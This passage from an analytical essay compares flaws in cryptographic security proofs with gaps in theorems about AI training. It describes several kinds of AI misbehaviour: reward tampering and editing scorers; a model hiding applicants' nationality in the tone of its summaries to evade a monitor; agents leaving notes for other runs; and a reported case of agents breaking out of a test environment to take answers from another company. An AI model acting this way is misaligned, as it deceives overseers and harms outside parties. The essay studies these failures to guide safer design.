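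In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. He said the proof was important because researchers had often found vulnerabilities in key-exchange protocols that lacked one. In his version, the check value depends on both points in full, while in the Bluetooth standard it depends only on their x coordinates.

The difference was easy to miss because Lindell treated the curve as an abstract group, meaning a set of elements with a rule for combining them. These elements have no coordinates, so his model could not represent a check on only one of a point's two coordinates.

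In an attack that Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published in 2018, the intruder changes the y coordinates but not the x coordinates, so the displays still match and the owner confirms the pairing. The altered points lie on different curves, and multiplying them by an even number always gives the same, known result. Each device's secret number is even half the time, so both are even in a quarter of pairings, and both devices then end up with a key that the intruder knows. According to Koblitz and Menezes, the attack worked against every implementation of Bluetooth. In Lindell's version of the protocol, the two displays would have differed with probability 0.999999.

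A device could also have detected the attack by checking that each incoming point lay on the right curve. Designers sometimes leave out such checks because a proof seems to hold without them. In HMQV, his faster variant of an existing key-exchange protocol, Krawczyk dropped a check on the other party's public key that the original designers had included to prevent a known attack. His proof contained flaws, and some versions of HMQV were open to the same attack. This is worse than an omission in a model, because Krawczyk used the theorem to justify removing a protection from the real system.

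### Putting the leak inside the model

In the 2000s, some cryptographers tried to cover side channels with a theorem instead of dealing with them one at a time, an approach they called leakage resilience. Their models give the attacker some information about the secret key, up to a fixed amount, and the theorem states that the system stays secure anyway. If the limit is half of a 256-bit key, for example, the attacker may learn up to 128 bits of information, and the proof holds whether that information came from timing, power use or a method that nobody has invented yet.

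Assuming a limit on leakage is an improvement on assuming that nothing leaks. But Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can assure a user that the leakage in an attack will stay below the limit. How much a device leaks depends on how it is built, how close the attacker can get and how the rest of the system works, and the protocol determines none of these.

Small leaks also add up over a long attack. If each signature leaks a hundredth of a bit of new information about a 256-bit key, an attacker reaches the 128-bit limit after 12,800 signatures. To apply the theorem, an engineer would have to bound the leak per signature for every possible measurement and replace the key before the total reaches the limit. Such a theorem would not cover the TLS attacks, which recovered the text of messages without learning anything about the key.

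Koblitz and Menezes add that leakage-resilient protocols tend to be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to work with and makes practical countermeasures harder to add. They consider it hopeless to capture all side channels in a formal model and recommend dealing with each leak as it comes. But a defence against one leak can create another. For example, programmers often add dummy steps so that a 0 in the key takes as long to process as a 1. An attacker who can disturb the device during a step can then see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the step was a dummy and the key bit was 0.

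Their objection is convincing to anyone who treats the leakage limit as an unmeasured property of a device. It is a weaker argument against the research, since a proof that tolerates some leakage still leaves more room for error than one that tolerates none. A designer has to weigh that margin against the added complexity.

Other theorems have the unintended effect of hiding side channels. Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Anton Mityagin proved that asking a receiver whether given tags are valid does not help an attacker forge messages. A designer could therefore leave such questions out of the model. But a practical attack on tags uses the time the receiver takes to answer them, and a model without the questions cannot represent that timing.

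### Compilers and processors

Even a correct program can lose its protection against timing attacks when it is compiled. The usual defence is constant-time code, which ImperialViolet defines as code that runs the same instructions and accesses the same memory locations whatever the secret is.

When a program has to choose one of two values depending on a secret bit, a careful programmer calculates both and combines them with arithmetic, so that the same instructions run in either case. A compiler may recognise this as a choice and replace it with a branch, which runs different instructions depending on the bit. The branch may be faster and always gives the same result as the arithmetic. The replacement is correct by the usual standard, because compilers normally guarantee a program's results but not its timing.

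Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, calls this a systematic problem for cryptographic software. His company, Cryspen, uses machine-checked proofs to verify many core parts of its encryption library, but the proofs apply to the source code. Cryspen follows strict coding rules to discourage the compiler from introducing side channels, but it gives no formal guarantee that the finished program is free of them. Bhargavan advises users worried about such attacks to contact the company before using the library. Tools that analyse code closer to what the processor runs can rule out some kinds of leak, and Cryspen plans to work with researchers who check compiled programs.

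Constant-time code can still leak secrets through the processor that runs it. ImperialViolet's definition refers to a machine that executes instructions in order, but most modern processors rearrange them. A chip's power draw also depends on the data it handles, so someone who measures the power can learn about a secret even if the instructions never vary. Many processors slow down when they draw too much power, so the same sequence of instructions can take longer for some secrets than for others. Constant-time code is therefore secure relative to a model of the processor, just as the TLS theorems were relative to a model of the protocol.

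The ElGamal encryption scheme was vulnerable at more than one of these levels. It has a security proof for attackers who know only the public key, but *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes two weaknesses in its use in OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting email. The standard could be read in several incompatible ways, and attackers could exploit combinations of software that followed different readings. Separately, a side-channel attack could recover the decryption key.

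### Omissions that were already in writing

In the TLS and Bluetooth cases, the details that undid the proofs were public long before the attacks. The 1999 TLS standard specified the padding, the 2006 version described the timing difference, and the Bluetooth standard stated that the check value used only the x coordinates. Someone comparing each theorem with the standard line by line could have found all three details.

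It would have been much harder to tell which items on the list mattered. Every model leaves out a great deal, most of it harmless, and for TLS it took attacks to show which omissions mattered. The first padding attack came in 2002, and the first proof to model TLS padding in full followed nine years later. Koblitz and Menezes describe this history as a cycle in which researchers prove a model secure, attackers use a detail it omits, and both the protocol and the model change to exclude that attack.

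The proofs were still useful. Krawczyk's main recommendation in 2001 was to encrypt first and add the tag afterwards. A receiver following that order rejects an altered message before checking its padding, which would have prevented the padding attacks. AlFardan and Paterson later listed this order as a possible defence. The 2011 proof exposed the danger of short tags while that danger was still hypothetical. The researchers who found these attacks also kept working on proofs, and Degabriele and colleagues still consider provable security important in designing and analysing cryptographic systems.

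Patton and Shrimpton (2018), in *Partially Specified Channels*, tried to anticipate omissions of this kind. Standards leave many details to the programmer, and proofs typically ignore those details or fill them in with something convenient. Patton and Shrimpton let the attacker choose them instead, so that a system proved secure in their model is secure however programmers handle those details. They applied this method to the part of TLS 1.3 that encrypts messages and found that its security depended crucially on details that the standard left open. The method covers only the decisions that the model represents, so a leak through the processor's power use would still need its own model.

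## What proofs about training leave out of the model

A proof about training has the same kind of gap as the TLS proofs if a system's behaviour can affect its score, or the world, by a route the model leaves out. Most of these routes are ordinary parts of a training setup: the program that calculates the reward, the network connection, files left over from earlier runs and the hardware that does the arithmetic.

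### A reward that the agent can change

The theorems about unhackable proxies and policies kept close to a base policy assume that the reward is a fixed function, which may be a poor proxy but which the agent cannot alter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for a general-purpose agent, because the computer that stores its rewards is part of its environment. A coding agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit the tests, or the script that counts how many tests pass.

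Researchers call this reward tampering. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering if the state, meaning the model's description of the situation, captures tampering's effects. For the coding agent, the state would have to include the contents of the test files and the scoring script. If it includes only the program under repair, a run with an edited test can be identical in the model to an honest run, and no reward defined on that model can distinguish them. Even with a complete state, the penalty for tampering has to come from machinery the agent has not altered.

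Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, built a model that includes this problem. It has the usual situations, actions and true reward, and adds a corruption function C, which can differ from one situation to the next:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper models this with a function C that maps the true reward to the reward the robot observes. In the shower, C turns any true reward into 1, and elsewhere it may leave rewards unchanged. The same kind of function can describe bugs in a scoring program and hijacked reward signals.

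If rewards can be corrupted in any way, an agent cannot learn from experience what to do. Suppose a robot's sensor reads 1 when the robot showers and 0 when it bakes cakes. The readings may be right, or the sensor may be reversing every reward, so that baking is worth 1 and showering 0. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, a robot that always showers loses nothing in one world and 100 points in the other. A robot that divides its time equally loses 50 in each, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. Everitt and colleagues proved a general "no free lunch" theorem, which says that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

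A useful theorem therefore needs an assumption about which rewards to trust. Everitt and colleagues assume that some situations are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even under these assumptions, an agent can lose almost everything. In environments they construct with two corrupt situations, 100 situations outside the safe set and plenty of genuine high rewards, the average loss approaches 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1. This applies even to an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward. After visiting every situation, it has only one reading for each and nothing to check them against, so it may settle on a corrupt one.

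The agent is stuck because it learns the reward of a situation only while it is there, where the reading may be distorted. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. For example, a supervisor could tell the robot in the laboratory what showering is worth. If at most q situations are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every situation that it can observe either from a safe situation or from more than 2q situations, because most of those observations will be right. With two corrupt situations, five observations are enough. If every situation can be observed in one of these ways, the agent's average regret shrinks to zero.

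The bound on the learning time is finite but very large. For ten situations, two actions and an average of up to five steps to get from one situation to another, it is about 20 million steps, because the agent in the proof explores at random. The limit on corruption is harder to meet in practice. Five test scripts in a folder that the coding agent can edit do not count as five observations under the theorem, because a single edit could corrupt them all. Reviewers who run the finished program on a separate machine with their own tests come closer to providing such observations.

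Without decoupled feedback, an agent can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among the options that look good enough. Suppose at least 20 of 100 situations have a true reward of 0.8 or more, and at most two are corrupt. An agent that picks at random among those with an observed reward of at least 0.8 will choose a good one at least 20 times in 22. Its average true reward is then at least about 0.73, while an agent that picks the highest observed reward may get almost nothing. This works only when good situations greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

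### Later work on reward tampering

Decoupled feedback helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this on language models. In the game, one of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. When the reports reverse, either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie. The prompt then adds one verified record, which shows a round's real result next to the scorekeeper's report. A scorekeeper who starts lying never stops, so one record is enough to tell which happened.

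The two largest models caught nearly every lying scorekeeper. But one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time even when nothing had changed, and its accuracy depended heavily on which round the record checked. These were older models that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current models may well do better. Still, a developer who relies on the theorem about decoupled feedback would also have to test whether their model can tell honest scorekeepers from lying ones.

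Other researchers have included tampering in the model as an action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an action called REWIRE, which fixes every future reward at a set value, and proves under its assumptions that an ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by taking it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents on a puzzle with a key and a locked door, using bounded rewards modelled on needs that can be satisfied. The agents solved the puzzle in 71 of 80 runs without a tampering action and in 2 of 80 with one. On a harder puzzle, adding the action reduced successes from 20 of 20 runs to none, though the researchers had expected six. A theorem proved for the puzzle without the tampering action would have been correct, but it would not have applied to agents that could tamper.

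In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper. They distinguish changing the reward function (for instance, by editing the scoring script) from changing the information that function receives (for instance, by covering a camera). They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. If the design has no such chain through the scoring script, even a far more capable agent has nothing to gain from editing it.

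In one such design, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. Suppose a coding agent considers replacing the scoring script with one that always returns full marks. The current script would still give the resulting broken program a low score, so the agent has little reason to choose that plan. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns this idea into a practical learning method.

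These results depend on the diagram being complete. A missing arrow is an assumption that one thing cannot affect another, and a single overlooked connection can restore the incentive. Everitt and colleagues also analyze only the objective that the designers build in, so their results do not cover a trained model that has acquired goals of its own.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that tampering needs a different remedy from other reward hacking. Designers can fix a reward that measures the wrong thing by writing a better one, but this does not help if the agent controls the measurement. In that case, they have to keep the reward signal out of the agent's reach.

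### Beyond the test environment

Even a model that allows for corrupt rewards has a fixed list of situations and actions, and a capable agent may do something not on it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), they took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind".

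In its later technical report, OpenAI classified this behaviour as reward hacking. The test was supposed to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness in the software it was given. A theorem about that task would cover actions such as inspecting the software and trying an exploit. It would not cover breaking into another company's servers, and its true reward would not include the harm to that company. The proxy could have been unhackable over every policy in the model without restricting what these agents did.

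The lower bound for policies close to a trusted base policy would not have helped either. It requires the trained policy to visit only situations and actions that the base policy also visits. Agents that leave the environment violate this condition, so the theorem does not cover them, but a developer would find out only by noticing that they had left.

Impossible tasks increased the incentive to get answers illegitimately. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. If a task has no legitimate solution, a policy can score above zero on it only by cheating. OpenAI also found that acting outside the permitted bounds had sometimes earned a reward during training, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run.

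A developer could make a theorem about the intended task apply by assuming that the agent cannot affect anything outside the environment. The safety case for debate makes a similar assumption when it places its research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. But much of the guarantee then depends on network security rather than mathematics. OpenAI had described its test environment as "highly isolated", and after the incident it added separate layers of isolation so that a single failure would not let an agent out.

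### Plans that pay off later

A reward hack can also extend over several steps, each of which looks acceptable by itself. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MONA* with a model that first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scores the tests for validity and correctness but ignores how much of the problem they cover. The first model can therefore write ten correct but trivial tests, which a poor program will pass.

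Their training method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers sensible.

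Suppose trivial and thorough tests both score 1, and the program then scores 1 on trivial tests but 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total score, which is 2 with trivial tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the first score, which is 1 for both, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one over the other. If the overseer also gives approval for coverage, MONA favours thorough tests.

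Farquhar and colleagues prove this with the causal diagrams that Everitt's group developed. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for that step, but not later situations or rewards. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to influence all of them. The proof is short because MONA's objective leaves out later rewards.

In the experiments, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. In the programming task, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on tests the model itself had written, but lower on good tests it had not seen.

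In another task, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide each one from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same finances with more doubt when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. It scored higher than any model could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

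In a small grid world, a camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in to score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and approval reflected how good that decision was. The model being trained learned to use the sentiment of its summaries to signal nationality to the frozen model. A developer who automates approval by checking results would lose the method's protection.

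MONA has no effect on hacks that take a single step, so in the programming task the model could still special-case each test. The model also has an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives approval. The theorem describes what training rewards, so it does not rule out a model that pursues a long-term hack for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, so that more hacks fall within one step, where the overseer can see them.

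The method can also rule out good actions that an overseer fails to recognise as good. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered the risks of the systems then in use limited, so they did not recommend MONA for them. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

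The incentive theorem covers a single episode, and most theorems about training assume that every episode starts afresh. OpenAI found a case where this assumption was false. Agents working on separate tasks left notes on shared infrastructure, and agents in other runs found and used them. The policy was therefore changing the environment for its own later training, and a visit count calculated for isolated episodes does not describe agents that can exchange answers. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply.

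### Arithmetic on real hardware

Proofs about neural networks usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, calculated exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example. In a standard 64-bit number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may use a different order on each machine or each run.

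Rounding causes trouble for verifiers, which are programs that prove properties of a network. A typical property is that every image within a small distance of a given image gets the same label. Sound verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their proofs are about a network that computes exactly. Running the verifier with perfect precision would not help, because the network in use would still round.

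Szász and colleagues exploited this difference by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently for a particular combination. A sum like the one above can trigger the change, since it gives 0 on one machine and 1 on another. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' behavior in use. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already reported cases where rounding made two verifiers wrong. The newer attacks also work when the verifier and the network use the same precision.

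An attacker has to plant such a switch, and these experiments give no evidence that ordinary training would produce one. But a developer who receives a model from someone else cannot treat a proof about its exact weights as a proof about its behaviour on a particular machine. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as one way to make the proof match the behaviour. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for networks that run on ordinary floating-point hardware.

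### Shuffled data in private training

A similar gap affected one of the strongest guarantees in machine learning. Differential privacy limits how much a single person's record can influence the result of training. In a talk on guarantees, Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, called it a gold standard alongside cryptography. The definition compares two datasets that differ in one record. For every set E of possible results,

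Pr(result in E with one dataset) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in E with the other) + δ

A small ε means that someone who sees the trained model can learn little about whether a particular record was in the data. The quantity δ allows for a small probability of exceptions.

The standard training method, DP-SGD, works through the data in batches, limits the effect of each record on each update and adds random noise. Calculations of ε usually assume Poisson sampling, in which each record has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Most software instead shuffles the records and splits them into batches of equal size, which is faster and easier to program. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD used shuffling in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

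*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. With 10,000 steps, a δ of one in a million and little noise, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling and above 10.99 for shuffling. The factor e^ε is then at most about 7 in the reported guarantee and more than 59,000 for the software that actually runs. In this case, shuffling gives almost no more privacy than processing the records in a fixed order. With 2.6 times as much noise, both values of ε are much smaller, but the value for shuffling is still at least eight times higher.

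The difference arises because shuffled batches have a fixed size and every record appears in exactly one of them. Even the batches without a particular record can therefore reveal something about which batch contains it. With independent sampling, the contents of one batch reveal nothing about the others. For a large enough ε, shuffling has the smaller δ and so gives the stronger guarantee, but otherwise the reported figure may understate the privacy loss.

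*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) has since introduced a practical way to use Poisson sampling on large datasets, and shown that the gap remains substantial when training goes through the data several times. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) proves tight bounds for a different sampling scheme. Yet *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling for efficiency. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) found that leading implementations often shuffle but report guarantees calculated for Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy does remind users that it assumes Poisson sampling when it calculates a guarantee.

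### Counterparts in cryptography

Each of these omissions resembles one that weakened a cryptographic proof or its use.

| Assumption in a theorem about training | What can happen | Counterpart in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change the reward function | It edits the scorer or blocks a sensor | An attacker disturbs a device while it computes |
| Actions affect only the modelled task | Agents break into outside systems | TLS response times reveal what the encrypted messages hide |
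| An overseer can judge each step separately | Acceptable steps combine into a hack | Small leaks add up over thousands of signatures |
| Every episode starts afresh | Agents use notes from other runs | TLS 1.0 used the end of one message to start encrypting the next |
| Arithmetic is exact | Results depend on order and precision | A compiler adds branches to constant-time code |
| Each batch is an independent random sample | The software shuffles the data | The Bluetooth proof checks both coordinates, but real devices checked one |

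Unlike encryption, training reinforces any leak that raises the score. The timing differences in TLS did no harm until somebody outside the system found a way to use them, and using the protocol did not make them larger. But suppose a policy accidentally finds a way to edit its scorer once in 10,000 runs. Over a million runs, that would happen about 100 times even if the policy never changed. In training, each success also makes the next more likely, so a leak's rate at the start does not reliably predict its rate at the end.

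This does not apply equally to every row of the table. Training does not select for an arithmetic switch that acts only after deployment, because the switch never affects the training score. The shuffling problem weakens privacy from the first step, whatever the model learns. A model that engages in exploration hacking may also leave a leak unused until later. But if an omitted route leads to the reward, a developer should expect training to find it, even if agents rarely use it in early tests.

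## Checking the assumptions and the size of the numbers

A theorem can be useless even if its model includes every route to the reward, because an assumption may be false or the numerical bounds may be too weak to matter. Cryptographers have had both problems with correct proofs.

### An idealised component

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits that looks random. Many security proofs treat it as a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated. No real hash function can behave this way, because it is a short program that anyone can read.

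In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that a scheme proved secure with a random oracle can be insecure with any real hash function. In simplified form, their counterexample takes a secure signature scheme and adds a rule that the signer returns the secret key if the message is a short program that predicts the hash function's outputs. No short program can predict a random oracle, so the security proof still holds. But every real hash function is a short program, so an attacker can submit the function's code and receive the key.

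No sensible designer would include such a rule. Koblitz and Menezes wrote that the random-oracle model was known to fail only for contrived protocols like this one, and they considered using the model "relatively innocuous". They also noted that some schemes redesigned to avoid random oracles had become easier to attack by disturbing the device during a computation.

Their review was last updated in 2021. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, an attack on a standard protocol used in practice. The protocol lets a prover convince a checker that a program produces a certain output without the checker rerunning the program. In the interactive version, the checker sends random challenges, and a false claim passes only if a challenge happens to be one of a few values. With the Fiat-Shamir method, the prover instead hashes its own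 messages and uses the result as the challenge, so the two don't need to interact.

If the hash function were a random oracle, a cheating prover could not steer the challenge towards a convenient value. But the program that the proof is about can contain the real hash function, calculate the challenge in advance and prepare values that will pass. For any hash function, the three researchers could build a program and a proof of a false statement about its output that would pass. They could also rewrite any program, without changing what it computes, so that a false proof about it would pass. The attack requires the attacker to choose how the program is written, and it cannot be used to forge ordinary signatures.

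A theorem about training idealises in a similar way if it assumes that a grader's errors are random and independent. Under that assumption, if a grader passes 2% of broken programs, three gradings will all pass a broken program about eight times in a million. But perhaps the grader passes every program whose comments claim that the tests succeeded, and 2% of broken programs contain such a comment. The measured error rate is still 2%, but a model that learns to write the comment will pass all three gradings every time.

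### A problem that few people have studied

Mathematicians have looked for a fast way to factor large numbers for centuries without finding one, but many proofs assume that much newer problems are hard. In 2013, Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi proposed the first approximate multilinear map. With such a map, any number of people could agree on a secret key after each published one message. Other researchers soon used multilinear maps to design many more protocols, including ways to hide how a program works while letting people run it.

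The security of these designs depended on new assumptions about the maps. According to Koblitz and Menezes, researchers proposed four variants of the main assumption, and others showed that all four were false. The attacks also broke several of the program-hiding schemes. In another case, the designers of an encryption scheme claimed that breaking it would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. Attackers recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one recommended setting and 30 minutes for another.

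A new assumption may also survive for years because nobody has much reason to attack it. Koblitz and Menezes describe a researcher who solves a supposedly hard problem that appears in only one proof. If the reduction goes only one way, solving the problem invalidates the proof but may not break the protocol. The designers can then make the researcher's work irrelevant by publishing another proof with a slightly different assumption.

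Theorems about training have the same difficulty. For instance, the symmetric-solutions assumption is that every bad output has a good counterpart with a similar score. It has received far less scrutiny than the assumption that factoring is hard, so the lack of a published counterexample is weak evidence for it.

### An assumption that contains the conclusion

Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai warned that cryptography could reach the point where "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure". Koblitz and Menezes, who quote the warning, say that some assumptions are already little more than restatements of the attacker's task. A reduction based on such an assumption is correct but establishes almost nothing.

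Such a theorem is easy to write about reward hacking. If the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than 0.05 on anything the trained policy does, then the policy's average true reward is within 0.05 of its average proxy reward. The proof takes one line. But the theorem assumes that the trained policy does not seriously hack its reward, and the developer wanted to find out whether it does.

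The floor for policies kept close to a trusted one is less circular. It assumes a correlation only on the base policy's behaviour, and the proof extends this to the trained policy. A developer can study the base policy before training begins, and so can gather evidence for the assumption without first establishing the conclusion. The 0.05 assumption can't be checked this way because it concerns a policy that does not exist at that point.

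### An assumption whose size changes

A hard problem can stay hard while the protection it provides falls. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and signatures, is insecure if someone can factor its public key, the product of two large primes. Researchers measure progress in factoring on a list of challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September 2026, as Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*. Lu, who works at the AI company Cognition, used graphics processors and AI agents, according to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

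On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's model Claude, as he reports in *RSA-896* (2026). He used idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). By the standard estimate for the best published method, factoring the 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit number that set the old record.

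*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks these records, attributes them to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that the 2,048-bit keys in common use are about 35 billion times harder to break than the key broken in the new record. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder, so the same progress matters far more for 1,024-bit keys.

Factoring records measure only one line of attack. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report of a method that forges RSA signatures without factoring the key and needs orders of magnitude less computing. Then, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at both companies had used unreleased models to find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

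The companies withheld the details. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency had already urged operators of national security systems to move to such methods faster. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the problem. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

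A reduction to factoring remains a valid theorem, but the protection it offers depends on how hard factoring is at the time. Many assumptions about training will become outdated faster. If a safety argument assumes that a model cannot find a flaw in its grader within a million attempts, somebody has to retest that assumption for every new model, including unreleased ones.

### How much strength a proof loses

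Even if the assumption and its size are both right, a proof can lose most of the strength on the way to its conclusion. Suppose an attacker breaks a scheme in time T with probability ε, and the reduction uses that attacker to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The tightness gap is

(T′ × ε) / (T × ε′)

A gap near 1 means breaking the scheme is about as hard as solving the problem. With a gap of 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least 1/2⁴⁰ of the effort needed to solve the problem.

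*Another Look at Provable Security* (Menezes, 2012), a talk on joint work with Koblitz and others, gives an example. In a signature scheme called RSA-FDH, the signer hashes a message and applies a secret RSA operation to the result. The classic proof treats the hash function as a random oracle and hides the hard problem in one of the oracle's answers. A forgery solves the problem only if it uses that answer. If the forger asks for 2⁶⁰ hashes, the chance is one in 2⁶⁰, so the gap is 2⁶⁰.

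Suppose that solving the RSA problem for a 1,024-bit key takes at least 2⁸⁰ steps. The proof then guarantees that a forgery takes at least 2⁸⁰ / 2⁶⁰ = 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, which a laptop can run in around a millisecond.

The theorem guarantees somewhat more than this figure suggests, because asking for 2⁶⁰ hashes itself takes 2⁶⁰ steps. A forger who stops after 2⁴⁰ steps can have asked for at most 2⁴⁰ hashes, so the gap is 2⁴⁰ and the guaranteed effort is 2⁴⁰ steps. That is still less than twenty minutes' work at a billion steps per second.

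To guarantee 2⁸⁰ steps with the original gap, designers would need a key of at least 4,000 bits, and Menezes says nobody would take such a recommendation seriously. People instead assume that the gap is a weakness of the proof and that the scheme is stronger than the theorem shows. They may be right, since a better proof might exist. Menezes calls the alternative the "nightmare scenario", in which the scheme is as weak as the theorem allows and nobody has found the attack yet.

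### From one user to many

This failure has already happened with the tags that reveal tampering with a message. The usual definition of security covers one user with one secret key. A reduction extends the proof to n users by guessing which one the attacker will succeed against. The guess is right one time in n, so the tightness gap is n.

Menezes gives an attack by Eli Biham that exploits this gap. About a million users (2²⁰) have 80-bit keys, and the attacker obtains every user's tag for the same message. The attacker then tries keys one at a time, calculating the tag each would give and comparing it with all the collected tags. Finding at least one user's key this way takes about 2⁶⁰ attempts, compared with up to 2⁸⁰ for a particular user's key.

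The attack fails if each pair of users adds its own public string to its messages, because a calculated tag can then match only one pair. The known proof for this repaired scheme still has the same gap of n, so a tightness gap measures how much the theorem fails to guarantee, but we can't use it to tell whether a scheme is vulnerable.

### Failure rates in training

A guarantee for a trained model also has to be judged against the number of tasks the model will perform. Suppose a theorem limits reward hacking to one task in 10,000. Over ten million tasks, that allows an expected 1,000 failures. Keeping the chance of even one failure below 1% would require a limit of one in a billion per task.

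A theorem is attractive here because testing cannot establish such low failure rates. It takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to support a limit of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, and about three billion to support one in a billion. But a theorem guarantees its limit only if its assumptions are true. If there is a 1% chance that one of them is false, that chance is ten million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

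Whether failures are related doesn't change their expected number, but it does affect when they happen. Users of cryptography normally have independent keys, so one stolen key doesn't reveal another. Copies of a model, however, share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. The 1,000 failures might be scattered over a year, or might all come in the week when customers start sending a new kind of task.

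Selecting among a model's outputs also multiplies the risk. Suppose a model produces 1,000 programs for each task, a grader picks the one with the highest score, and any hacked program outscores all the honest ones. If the limit for a single output allows one program in 10,000 to be a hack, the grader could still pick a hack in about 9.5% of tasks.

### Theorems without numbers

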